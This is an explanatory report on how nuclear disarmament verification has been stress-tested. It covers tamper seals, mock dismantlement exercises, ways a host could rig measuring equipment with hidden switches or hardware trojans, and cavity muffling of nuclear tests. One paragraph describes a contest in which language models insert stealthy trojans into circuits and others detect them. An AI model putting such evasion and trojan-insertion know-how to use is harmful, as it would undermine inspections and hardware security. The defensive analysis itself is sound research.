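The IAEA has since introduced a "field verifiable passive seal", which an inspector can check on the spot with a handheld device. Inspectors get results sooner, but they have to rely on the device, and Johnston blamed that kind of reliance for some failures of electronic seals.

Sandia has worked on materials that "bruise" when tampered with. *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) describes a container with beads that turn brown if someone tampers with it. According to DSIAC, a US defense information center, the work aims to address the IAEA's concern that cheaters could bypass and repair its seals or counterfeit them. An irreversible bruise would make repair much harder, but a host able to make a convincing new container could discard the bruised one before the next inspection. Public results of hostile tests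 on these devices, including any from 2025 or 2026, are hard to find.

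## The UK–Norway and UK–US dismantlement exercises

Johnston's team attacked seals one at a time, but a warhead inspection combines seals with radiation detectors, cameras, escorts and an agreed timetable. To test whether these parts work together, governments have rehearsed inspections, with officials and scientists playing the host and the inspector. Britain started one series of rehearsals with the United States in the early 2000s and another with Norway in 2007. The rehearsals revealed many practical problems but much less about cheating, because the organizers do not seem to have asked any host to cheat.

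Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, were the first such pair to work together on verifying nuclear disarmament. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) commits all its members to pursue disarmament, so countries without nuclear weapons have an interest in checking that it happens. The treaty also bars nuclear-armed members from helping them build a warhead, which a close look inside one might do. According to *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010), a working paper by the two governments, the Norwegian researchers wanted to know how a country like theirs could still increase confidence in another country's disarmament.

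To avoid leaking real secrets, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state, and Britain played "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Torland was about to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and had invited Luvania to verify the dismantling of one. The organizers set up a mock weapons laboratory in Norway and used a radioactive cobalt source in place of the bomb's plutonium core. The Luvanian inspectors made a familiarization visit in December 2008 and returned for the inspection in June 2009.

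### The 2009 monitoring visit

Torland asked each inspector for a short CV before the visit so that it could pretend to run security checks. On site, the inspectors worked from a station in a low-security area, where they could use their own equipment. The two teams met there each morning to review the day's work. To enter the high-security area, the inspectors showed identification, gave up their phones and watches, and went through a metal-detector search.

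Beyond that point the inspectors worked under managed access, a set of rules that shield sensitive objects and information. Escorts and guards stayed with them, shrouds covered some of the equipment, and markings showed where they could not go. They took notes in numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read at the exit. Torland supplied every instrument for this area, and its staff took the measurements and attached the seals while the inspectors watched.

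The inspectors did not watch the dismantling, so they tried to control everything that went into and out of the room. They first had the empty room swept with gamma and neutron monitors, in case someone had hidden radioactive material there, and then had its interior sealed. After that, everyone and everything entering or leaving passed a radiation check, except the sealed containers that Torland declared to hold the bomb or its parts. If the sweep and the seals were sound, the core could leave only in a declared container.

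A host that supplies the seals can also supply duplicates. The inspectors therefore mixed glitter into an adhesive and applied it to each seal, creating a random pattern that would be hard to copy. They photographed the pattern and later compared images by switching between them on their own computer.

The hosts took the bomb apart in stages over several days. At agreed points they presented it, or what remained of it, each time in a different sealed container. The teams tested each of these containers with an information barrier that the two countries had built together. The barrier showed a green light if it detected the declared radioactive material, and it showed green all four times. The teams also checked that the other containers held nothing radioactive. Afterwards, the teams swept the room again, and the core went into a monitored store.

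The inspectors reported "a high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, but they could not confirm that the first container had held an Odin bomb. A few inspectors had seen its outer casing and compared it with documents giving dimensions and serial numbers, but Torland had supplied those documents. An unbroken chain of custody proves only that the object at the end is the same one as at the beginning, not that it was a bomb. The organizers called this the "initialisation problem" and left it unsolved.

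### An unhelpful host in 2010

In December 2010 Britain played Torland and Norway played Luvania. The teams spent three days on a smaller task, a familiarization visit to a storage building at a British Atomic Weapons Establishment site. In the earlier exercises, the planners had told both teams that the process was collaborative. This time, according to *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative: Further Research into Managed Access*, they described the host as inexperienced with inspections, reactive, and concerned above all with security.

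Torland refused to provide maps of the site or details of the weapon container. It let in four inspectors at a time for at most 75 minutes. The Norwegians thought the limit applied to time in the room with the container, but the hosts counted all time in the building, so changing into protective clothing used up a significant part of the visit.

The teams also tested a safeguard against rigged seals. The inspectors picked two sets at random from the hosts' supply, took one away to examine destructively and left the other for use on the container. The safeguard only partly worked, because both sides lost sight of the second set at times before the hosts attached it, which would have given a dishonest host a chance to switch the seals. MacArthur and colleagues proposed the same approach for measuring equipment.

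The inspectors completed their formal tasks but had little confidence in the results. They could not identify the routes a host might use to divert material, or judge whether Torland could spoof the radiation detector they planned to use later. The Initiative concluded that a cooperative host makes inspection easier and increases confidence.

The inspectors were less confident in 2010 than in 2009, although the 2010 hosts were no less honest, only less helpful. The comparison is rough, since the site, the teams and the task had also changed. But a host that meant to cheat would have good reason to be as charming as the Norwegians were in 2009. The two governments' 2015 working paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, warns that inspectors may mistake trust in the other party for confidence in their own ability to detect a change in its behavior. With King's College London, the Initiative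 ran six exercises for students from 2013 onwards to study how trust and confidence each develop.

### The UK–US exercise of 2010 and 2011

Britain and the United States could work with real warheads because a 1958 agreement allows them to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons. If a method of protecting a secret failed, the secret would reach only people allowed to have it. NNSA (2017), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, describes several joint exercises at working weapons plants. In 2006, staff at Pantex gave the British visitors scripted answers to avoid revealing anything by accident, and the visitors began to wonder whether they were talking to real employees. In 2008, at Burghfield in England, the teams only simulated the information barrier, and an American physicist performed its function by hand.

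The largest exercise began in 2010. Hauck and Russell (2016), in *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise*, report that the Americans played "Tachonia", the inspector, and the British played "Avalonia", the host. The two sides spent about 18 months negotiating a treaty, the procedures and the equipment. In November 2011, at Burghfield, Avalonia dismantled a realistic mock-up that contained real fissile material and simulated explosives. The teams enclosed the work in a "Room-within-a-Room", a boundary of cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals and radiation portals meant to show whether anyone removed or swapped the material.

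This exercise included authenticating equipment, which the British and Norwegians had only pretended to do in 2009. Authentication caused the dispute mentioned earlier over the host's wish for an equal say. Hauck and Russell, quoted by FAS, describe how it escalated. The inspectors found it "intrusive and controlling" when the hosts asked to take part or wanted reasons for a decision. After the inspectors rebuffed them, the hosts began to doubt that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

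Both sides had a reasonable case. If an inspector explains why a component needs testing, a dishonest host learns which components are under suspicion. But a host with no say in the testing has no protection against a botched test that makes it look guilty. NNSA concluded that the exercise had highlighted a conflict between host certification and inspector authentication. Rivals can expect more serious disagreements over this than the UK and US, close allies who already share warhead secrets.

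### The hosts' instructions

None of these exercises appears to have been a red-team exercise in the sense used here, because the host was never told to make the verification system fail. In Norway the planners told both teams to collaborate. In 2010 they told the host to be difficult, but its goal was still to show that it was complying with the treaty. NNSA's fairly detailed list of aims for the 2011 exercise includes a full chain of custody and the authentication of equipment, but not a test of whether the inspectors could catch a deception.

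Nor does anyone seem to have scripted a diversion of material. After the 2009 visit the organizers listed "several points" at which the host might have diverted material or faked a measurement, and added that nobody could have known about these openings in advance. They had noticed the openings but had not arranged for the host to use them. Their report still makes it possible to work out what the inspectors might have missed:

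| What a cheating Torland could have tried | Why the inspectors might have missed it |
|---|---|
| Presenting the right radioactive material without a bomb | The information barrier checked only for the type of material |
| Rigging a detector | The host supplied the equipment, and nobody authenticated it during the exercise |
| Hiding a shielded container under a shroud | The hosts needed some of the shrouded tools for their work, so the inspectors could not seal them |
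| Getting past the seals | Some peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly |

By scripting deceptions, the organizers could have measured how often inspectors accept a fake, as Field Test 34 did. The 2009 visit included no fakes, and its four green lights were all for the object that Torland was supposed to present. A fake containing the same cobalt source would presumably have turned the light green just as often, in which case a green light would have been no evidence that the object was a bomb.

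### Arguments over cooperative play

The organizers had good reasons to start with a cooperative host. A country without nuclear weapons has little idea what inspecting a weapons plant involves, and a plant's staff may never have dealt with foreign inspectors. The exercises revealed problems that laboratory tests of equipment would have missed and that would have spoiled an inspection even with an honest host. In 2009 Torland had too few staff to both escort the inspectors and help them with their work. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts and could have made measurements without supervision, which put the host's secrets at risk.

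They also argued that both sides want an inspection to succeed. *The UK – Norway Initiative: Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop*, an account of a December 2011 meeting, points out that failure would reflect badly on the whole process and might damage the host's reputation. The organizers doubted that a host would risk using openings like those that arose in 2009, since it could not foresee them and they were unlikely to recur.

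Some delegates at the same workshop were less comfortable with this. They found the scenario realistic but noted that real inspections may take place in a more hostile atmosphere. The objection can be taken further, because a host that wants the inspection to succeed either is not the kind verification is meant to catch or has cheated and expects to get away with it. The argument about unforeseen openings is also weaker than it looks, because although Torland could not have predicted when an inspector would look away, it chose the shrouds and supplied the detectors. A real host could spend months planning how to exploit both.

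The organizers also had an interest in a good outcome. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), a study from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes British verification research as an important part of the country's disarmament diplomacy. An exercise in which the inspectors fail to notice a missing bomb would be awkward to present at an NPT conference. Still, the two governments reported the weaknesses they found quite openly, including those in the table above.

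Cooperative exercises therefore seem a sound way to find out whether an honest host can pass an inspection. To measure how often a dishonest host would pass, the planners would have to tell some hosts to cheat without letting the inspectors know which ones.

### LETTERPRESS and NuDiVe

Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership in 2015. Its first exercise, LETTERPRESS, took place at Royal Air Force Honington, a former British weapons base, as ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reported. According to a statement on Sweden Abroad, the website of Sweden's embassies, the players tested the chain of custody during storage and transport, and ways to confirm that the host had declared everything on the site. Hiding an undeclared item would have been an obvious way to test the latter, but it is unclear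 whether the planners did so.

Germany and France organized the NuDiVe exercises at a research center in Jülich, Germany. In the first, in September 2019, participants from 11 countries played inspectors, hosts and evaluators, as Kegler, Kirchner and colleagues recount. The inspectors had to make sure that nobody diverted fissile material while the hosts dismantled a notional warhead. The second, in April 2022, had the same general purpose but used newer equipment. Seven inspectors faced seven hosts, and the mock warhead contained radioactive barium and californium instead of plutonium, according to the University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022).

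The 2022 exercise ended without a clear verdict, and the University of Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* gives both teams' accounts of why. The hosts were supposed to have the container of nuclear material sealed in the room where they had done the dismantling. The electronic seal required a laptop, and the hosts believed the only one available had to stay in the equipment room. They suggested moving the unsealed container there, and the one inspector present agreed. Nobody had swept that room for radioactive material or sealed its other possible exits.

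The inspectors then reviewed the camera footage, which showed the container unattended while their colleague talked in the hallway. A host came in and rummaged through a box, and later leaned over the unsealed container while the inspector was busy with the seal. Then the only camera with a view of the container failed for about 20 minutes. The hosts maintained that an inspector had always been within sight of the container and that nobody could have removed anything. The inspectors concluded that they could not rule out a diversion.

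The move does not appear to have been a planned deception. The hosts called it a mutual mistake, and the evaluators complained that any departure from the procedures should have come from an exercise controller. The inspectors did not accuse the hosts of cheating, so it was not quite a false alarm, but a real host that had kept to its treaty would still have failed to prove it. Cooperative play is good at exposing this kind of failure. It is less useful for testing whether the inspectors would have caught a careful cheater, who would have avoided a move as obvious as taking the container to the wrong room.

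The inspectors had not kept continuous watch over the device that compared the warhead's radiation with a stored template. The evaluators considered this lapse far more serious than the possible loss of material from one warhead, because it could mean that "all future disarmament could be fake". A host that had secretly altered the device could use it to pass one fake warhead after another.

By October 2024 the Quad countries had held another exercise, with about 40 participants, at a little-used facility at Sandia. Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024) says the main novelty was continuous monitoring to make sure that a state does not secretly produce or maintain nuclear weapons. Testing such monitoring requires a host that tries to conceal something, but DSA does not mention any staged violation for the inspectors to find.

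## Checking measuring equipment supplied by the inspected state

The evaluators at Jülich worried more about a rigged measuring device than about one missing core. In a real inspection, the host would have the best opportunity to rig the device. *Technology R&D for Arms Control* (2001), a survey by the US Energy Department's Office of Nonproliferation Research and Engineering, reports that the American and Russian authorities that certify such devices each concluded that the host must supply them.

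Both countries classify the radiation a warhead emits, and a device built by the inspector could store or transmit what it records. For the same reason, the host will not let the inspector take a device home after it has measured a warhead.

Even a device that shows only lamps can leak information about the item being measured. Tolk gives the example of counting time, since a short measurement is enough only if the source is strong. In the simulation by Reinhardt and colleagues, the host wanted to hide which of two isotopes accompanied the caesium in a legitimate item. If an inspector already believed that the container held either a legitimate item with one isotope or a fake with the other, the lamp would reveal the isotope. At one setting, the "Valid" or "Invalid" display could reveal nearly 0.8 of a possible one bit of information about the isotope.

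Some treaties have let inspectors bring their own equipment, but only simple devices and on the host's terms. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought neutron counters had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the counters during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and it stored them in its own facility between uses.

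### Where a host could hide a switch

A hidden switch needs a trigger and an effect. The trigger could be a signal from the host's staff, a date, or some feature of the object in front of the detector. The effect could occur at any stage of the information barrier.

| Stage | What it does | Concealed change it admits | Obstacle for the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Turns radiation into electrical pulses | Altered sensitivity, or a part that adds false pulses | Realistic test objects are kilograms of weapons material |
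| Processing | Turns the pulses into measured values | Extra instructions in the software or extra circuits in a chip | The change has no effect until triggered |
| Decision | Compares the values with a threshold or a stored template | A shifted threshold, or a template made from a fake | The template is secret |
| Display | Lights the green or red lamp | Wiring that lights the green lamp whatever the decision | The inspector has to open the box |

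The display is the easiest stage to check, because a lamp needs very little wiring. The detector is harder to check. MacArthur and colleagues suggest using a generator that imitates the pulses from a radioactive object, but this would test only the electronics behind the detector.

At the decision stage, the risk depends on the type of barrier. An attribute system checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The inspector knows the threshold and can test the device with unclassified material. A template system compares the object's radiation with an earlier measurement of the same type of warhead. The inspector is not allowed to see that measurement. If the host made it on a fake, every identical fake will match, even if the device works perfectly. The Energy Department survey suggests letting inspectors choose at random which items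 the host measures for the template, then checking those items' attributes, though random choice does not help if all the items offered are fakes.

Inspectors can read the software's source code, but a tampered compiler, the program that translates the code into machine instructions, could add functions that the source code does not contain. Tolk therefore recommends buying both compilers and chips anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which order to tamper with. This protects the parts that the inspector buys, but not those that the host buys.

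### What the laboratories built

In June 1999 the United States demonstrated an information barrier to Russian and IAEA experts. At Los Alamos on 16 August 2000, it showed a Russian delegation a more ambitious one that measured the plutonium core, or "pit", of a real nuclear weapon. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the system confirmed the pit's declared characteristics without releasing classified information.

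The equipment checked six attributes. It looked for plutonium, a mass of at least 500 grams, and less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, which indicates weapons-grade material. It also checked whether the plutonium was metal rather than oxide, was roughly symmetrical, and dated from before 1997. The designers kept the thresholds loose because tight ones would have revealed details of the weapon. Even if the equipment worked as intended, a host could therefore pass by presenting half a kilogram of suitable plutonium and keeping the rest of what a real pit contained.

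The demonstration included a modest check for a hidden switch. The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the readings visible. They then closed the barrier and measured the pit. With the barrier still closed, they remeasured whichever sample the Russians chose. If the equipment had behaved differently in secure mode, the second result might have differed from the first. By design, the processors also received no signal indicating which mode the system was in.

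A switch could still have responded to the object instead of the mode. The two samples were an uneven stack of fuel-grade plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Both differed from a pit in the properties the equipment measured, so a rigged processor could have distinguished them from a pit without any outside signal.

The Americans also showed that the system shut itself down if someone tried to breach the barrier, an attack that would threaten the host's secrets. The program included no attack that would threaten the inspector's interests, such as a hidden switch or a fake pit. MacArthur and colleagues later classed the system as "host-driven", meaning that the host designs, builds and certifies the equipment before the inspector can examine it.

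Sandia took two other approaches. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) dates TRADS to 1999, when Sandia tested it at Pantex. TRADS needed only one gamma detector and ten minutes of counting. It detected highly enriched uranium indirectly, through a gamma ray associated with uranium-232, an impurity that such uranium almost always contains. A cheating host might therefore supply the impurity's signal without the weapons uranium.

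TRIS compared whole templates. Its "red side" handled the secret data, and its "black side" passed only approved messages to the display. In the original 2001 version, the unit that sorted pulses by energy sat outside the protected enclosure, and one programmable chip held data that the software check did not cover. Sandia corrected such weaknesses in a second version, completed in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* describes a further redesign with newer computing hardware and rearranged enclosures. The designers reported the early weaknesses themselves and did not credit a red team with finding them.

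Russian and American laboratories worked together on AVNG, a plutonium attribute system that combined a gamma detector with a neutron counter containing 164 detector tubes. MacArthur and colleagues treat it as a partial demonstration of joint development, in which both parties design the equipment and each keeps an identical reference copy. Joint design makes it easier to challenge an unexplained component, but it also teaches the host's engineers what the inspectors know how to look for.

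*Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), by the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, explains that the British and Norwegian information barrier could not check for a minimum mass because the host had not declared a mass. The two countries planned to add tests of mass and plutonium grade, but expected that even with these tests the barrier would show only that an object was consistent with a weapon.

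Published red-team findings on these devices are hard to find. The Energy Department survey lists vulnerability testing as part of the host's certification. By 2001 both countries had defined certification well, but the requirements for the inspector's authentication were still under discussion. Governments may have kept some assessments secret, but not all. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, includes a Los Alamos report, *A Vulnerability Assessment of a General Attribute Measurement System* (2001), in its collection *Information Protection & Information Barriers*. The report's title refers to a general design, not to a device that inspectors would use.

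### The arithmetic of random selection

Random selection lets the inspector take apart supposedly identical copies of the unit that measured a warhead, instead of the unit itself. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues note in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that the examination can then happen at the inspector's own facility, where engineers can have enough time to take the hardware and software apart completely.

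Suppose the host delivers ten units, of which the inspector uses one and dismantles three. The host succeeds if the unit in use is altered and the inspector finds nothing wrong with the other three. If dismantling always reveals a change and the host has altered *k* units, its chance of success is

P = (k / 10) × C(10 − k, 3) / C(9, 3)

Here C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three units from *n*. The first factor is the chance that the inspector uses an altered unit, and the second is the chance that all three dismantled units, drawn from the remaining nine, are sound. With two altered units, the result is 2/10 × 56/84, or 13.3%.

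If dismantling sometimes misses a change, altering more units becomes more attractive to the host. The table gives the host's chance of success, assuming each altered unit escapes detection independently of the others.

| Altered units that dismantling misses | 1 of 10 altered | 2 altered | 5 altered | All 10 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 13.3% | 6% | 0% |
| Half | 10% | 16.7% | 23% | 12.5% |
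| Nine in ten | 10% | 19% | 44% | 73% |

If dismantling always reveals an alteration, the host has the best chance of success when it alters two units, but the inspector would then catch it 53% of the time, four times as often as the cheating would succeed. A host that fears exposure might not risk that. If it alters only one unit, the inspector dismantles that unit 30% of the time, uses it 10% of the time, and leaves it among the six spares the other 60%. MacArthur and colleagues would keep the spares under joint seal for later use, so the host might get another chance.

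A host that alters one of ten units has a 10% chance of success, because the inspector may happen to pick that unit for the measurement. Dismantling more of the other units does not reduce this chance, and reducing it to 1% would take 100 units. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues suggest building detectors from small modules, which are cheaper to copy and easier to ship than whole systems. Their example is a neutron detector made of six slabs. But inspectors may lose track of modules that are too small.

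Assuming that misses are independent overstates the inspectors' chance of detecting cheating, because copies of the same alteration are likely to escape the same examination. Suppose the inspectors' method always finds half of all types of alteration and never finds the other half. A host that picks a type at random and puts it in all ten units would succeed 50% of the time, rather than the 12.5% calculated by assuming independence. A host that knows which types the inspectors miss would succeed every time.

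A red team therefore has to measure how often dismantling misses each type of alteration, because inspectors who reliably find one type may still miss another. The blind tests that Brotz proposed, in which one organization plants alterations and another looks for them, could supply these rates. If inspectors found one type of alteration in 30 out of 30 rigged units, they could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten alterations of that type. If the misses were independent, even a miss rate of one in ten would raise the host's best chance only from 13.3% to 14%.

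All these figures also hold only if nobody alters the chosen unit after selection. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues caution that random selection is no "panacea", because it replaces the problem of examining the equipment in the host's building with that of guarding it there. In the 2010 exercise, the British and Norwegian teams lost sight of a few seals during a single visit, and a large detector might have to stay under guard for much longer.

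### Hardware trojans and simpler chips

Dismantling is most likely to miss a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip or circuit. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues expect processors to be the hardest parts of treaty equipment to verify because they are usually the most complex (*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, 2016). Inspectors can compare a circuit board with a trusted copy using X-rays and microscopes, as Tolk recommends, but a modern processor may contain billions of transistors, and a trojan may need only a few. Some trojans would not show up in an image of the wiring because they change the chemical treatment of existing transistors but not the layout.

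Visual inspection is also inadequate for programmable chips, since their behavior depends on what someone has loaded into them. Brotz distinguishes two ways of checking such a design. In an exact comparison, inspectors look for any difference between the item and a trusted copy, which can be very reliable. When no trusted copy exists, they need a functional comparison, in which they work out what the design does and check that it performs the agreed functions and no others. This leaves more room for doubt, and Brotz notes that many of the necessary tools do not exist yet.

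The *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* was a contest at the 2026 IEEE International Symposium on Hardware Oriented Security and Trust. In its announced format, red teams use language models to insert stealthy trojans into small benchmark circuits, and blue teams use language models and other analysis tools to find the changes and work out what they do. Adding some untouched circuits would bring this close to the blind test that Brotz proposed. The contest could also generate a wider variety of trojans than a few specialists would invent. But a detection rate for small circuit designs would not transfer directly to a finished processor in a sealed device, where inspectors must first recover the design from the chip.

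Simpler chips leave fewer places to hide a trojan. *Hardware Security at the Limit*, a talk on nuclear verification, describes a radiation detection system that uses the 6502, a 1970s processor, and stores sensitive information on punched cards. Engineers designed the chip long before anyone thought of using it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to include a hidden switch to defeat such inspections. This is a better reason to trust the design than any individual chip, because a host could still put a modern counterfeit in an old package. The inspector would need to open some samples to find out, but checking a few thousand transistors is far easier than examining a modern processor.

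Another option is to supply the chip separately from its instructions. *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a joint report by Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, examines how an inspector can gain confidence in a host's field-programmable gate arrays. The user configures the circuits of these chips after manufacture, so the manufacturer need not know what they will do. A later Sandia proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, would have the parties provide the hardware separately from the software built into it. A trojan is harder to design for a program the designer has not seen, though a simple one that only forces the green lamp on might not depend on the program.

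Sandia has also tried to reduce the amount of secret data inside the barrier. Padilla's *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* describes a method that keeps only a running score instead of assembling a spectrum. As each gamma ray arrives, the device adds one point if the energy fits the expected material, subtracts one if the energy counts against that material, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. In one set of tests with barium-133, in which nobody was trying to fool the device, the method wrongly accepted other material 7% of the time under standard conditions and 36% to 40% of the time when the count rate changed.

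Padilla, Siefert and colleagues describe a related project in *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*. It used machine learning with ordinary commercial detectors and identified weapons-grade material with over 90% accuracy. They call robustness against spoofing "key", but accuracy on samples not designed to deceive does not measure it. A learned model may also be harder for an inspector to authenticate than a fixed threshold, because its numerical settings do not reveal what would trigger a false result.

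### Measurements without a secret to hide

Zero-knowledge methods are designed to remove the need for an electronic barrier. The measurement is set up so that a genuine item produces a result that reveals nothing about its design. The inspector can then watch the result directly and, in principle, record it with trusted electronics.

In Princeton's method, neutrons pass through the item into detectors that the host has preloaded with the negative of the expected image. If the item matches, the image and the negative add up to a uniform result. A cheating host could preload a negative that suits a fake, so the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use with the reference warhead and which with the item under test. A host that rigged one set would be caught about half the time, and its chance of success would fall with each repeated round. But the inspector cannot examine the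 detectors freely before the measurement, because the preloaded information is secret.

CONFIDANTE, developed by Peter Marleau and others at Sandia, avoids preloading. *Warhead confirmation techniques and considerations* (Brubaker, 2019) describes how it compares two objects placed on opposite sides of a neutron detector. A patterned mask rotates around the detector, with each opening on one side matched by a blocked area on the other. If both objects emit neutrons in the same way, the losses on one side balance the gains on the other, and the count rate stays constant apart from random variation. If they differ, the rate rises and falls as the mask turns. According to the trade publication GlobalSpec, the inspector can watch this happen, and the design is meant to accommodate both parties.

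Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed "physical cryptography". A beam passes through the warhead and then through a filter whose composition only the host knows, so the detector records a scrambled pattern. The inspector compares it with the pattern from a reference warhead behind the same filter. Areg Danagoulian, one of the physicists, told I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, that computers "can be hacked, while the laws of physics are immutable". FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* reported in 2016 that his colleague Scott Kemp called an earlier version "the first unspoofable warhead verification system". Danagoulian's team also tested whether inspectors could work backwards to the secret design.

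Danagoulian's point holds for the physics, because a trojan cannot change how neutrons pass through plutonium. But the measurement also depends on equipment that people build. A host could try to swap the filter between measurements, disturb the detector, or make a fake that differs too little to stand out from random variation. No red team could establish that such a system is "unspoofable" or "tamper-proof".

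Both template and zero-knowledge methods also need at least one warhead that the inspector already knows to be real, because two identical fakes would balance in CONFIDANTE. Brubaker lists this initialization problem as an open question, and the British and Norwegians also left it unsolved. Inspectors might choose the reference warhead from a deployed missile, since a state that depends on its missiles has a strong reason to put real warheads on them.

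Sandia National Laboratories' *Confirming dismantlement of nuclear warheads while protecting sensitive information* (2025) describes how Marleau's team looked for distinctive radioactive traces in the non-nuclear materials that leave a dismantlement plant. If those traces come from long exposure to a warhead's radiation, a newly made fake would lack them, although a host might substitute old parts from another weapon. Sandia calls the method "robust" and plans further measurements at Y-12 and Pantex. Those measurements could show how reliably real warheads leave the traces, but testing whether the method is robust would also require a team that tries to counterfeit the traces.

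## Ways to hide a nuclear test, from cavities to mine blasts

A state that wants new types of warheads may also want to test them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, prohibits all nuclear explosions. Unlike in a warhead inspection, the inspector monitoring this ban can keep many of its instruments out of the host's reach. A seismometer can detect an explosion thousands of kilometers away. But the host has the advantage of choosing where, when and how to test.

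Scientists have been working out how to exploit that advantage since 1959, first on paper and then with explosions. Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed muffling a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and American negotiators presented the idea in test-ban talks with Britain and the Soviet Union. The scientists acted as a red team, but not a disinterested one, because the Atomic Energy Commission, which sponsored RAND's follow-up work, ran the weapons program that a ban would have restricted. Others, however, checked the claims by experiment.

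### From magnitude to yield

The treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) has 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously to a center in Vienna, and another 120 that supply data on request. Other networks detect sound in air and water or sample the air for radioactive material. Analysts normally need signals from at least three stations to locate an event.

Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of seismic waves, so one full unit means waves ten times as large. To convert it into yield, the energy of the explosion, seismologists use formulas fitted to past tests. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) gives one based on Soviet tests in Kazakhstan:

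magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The formula applies to a "tamped" explosion in hard rock, with little or no space between the device and the rock. The same magnitude can correspond to a yield ten or more times larger in soft rock, or ten or more times smaller in clay or water.

Analysts also have to tell explosions from earthquakes, mainly by depth, location and the relative strength of different seismic waves. It counts as a defeat if they miss or misread a test, and as a false alarm if they mistake an earthquake or a mine blast for one.

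### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

A tamped explosion spends much of its energy melting and crushing rock, which creates strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy raises the gas pressure instead. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure on its walls is too low to deform the rock permanently. The explosion is then "fully decoupled", and a bigger cavity would not weaken the waves much further. The decoupling factor is how many times smaller the waves are than those from a tamped explosion of the same yield.

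Under the usual rule, the Latter criterion, the pressure on the wall should be no more than half the pressure from the weight of the rock above:

p ≤ ½ρgh

Here ρ is the density of the rock, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the depth. At a given depth, the cavity's volume has to increase in proportion to the yield.

Early estimates put the decoupling factor at about 300. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* explains that this figure compared a calculated explosion in a salt cavity with Rainier, a real explosion in Nevada tuff, a volcanic rock, so some of the reduction came from the change of rock. Project Cowboy made a fairer comparison in 1959, in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. The experimenters fired eight chemical charges in two spherical cavities and nine tamped charges nearby. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Underground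 Cavities* (Allen and Adams, 1961) reports that the measured factor was more than 100, compared with the 130 predicted by Latter's theory.

RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* then concluded that the decoupling factor falls only gradually when a cavity is too small for the explosion. A 20-kiloton test might therefore escape the monitoring network under discussion in Geneva, even in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed.

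Two pairs of nuclear explosions tested these ideas. On October 22, 1964, the United States set off Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kilotons, 830 meters down in a Mississippi salt dome. On December 3, 1966, it set off the 0.38-kiloton Sterling in the cavity Salmon had left. Calculations made just before the test gave a decoupling factor of about 125, but the measured factor was 72, plus or minus 8, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Sterling's seismic waves resembled those of a tamped explosion of about 5 tons.

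On March 29, 1976, the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a larger cavity at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, left by a 64-kiloton explosion in 1971. The 1976 explosion was too large for the cavity to decouple fully. The 1971 explosion had registered magnitude 6.06. If magnitude rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in yield, a tamped explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons would have registered about 5.2. The actual magnitude was 4.06, which implies a decoupling factor of only 12 to 15.

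| Experiment | Explosion | Cavity | Decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, 1959 | Chemical, from 20 pounds to about a ton | Salt, about 4 and 9 meters across | More than 100 |
| Sterling, 1966 | Nuclear, 0.38 kilotons | Salt, 33 meters across | About 70 |
| Azgir, 1976 | Nuclear, 8 to 10 kilotons | Salt, 74 meters across | 12 to 15 |
| Various tests in hard rock | Chemical, from a few pounds to about 10 tons | Various | About 20 to 40 |

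The Azgir test is evidence against RAND's claim that the decoupling factor declines gradually. The National Research Council concludes that the factor drops "precipitously" once the explosion is too large for the cavity. Computer models adjusted to match the Sterling test still gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times too high.

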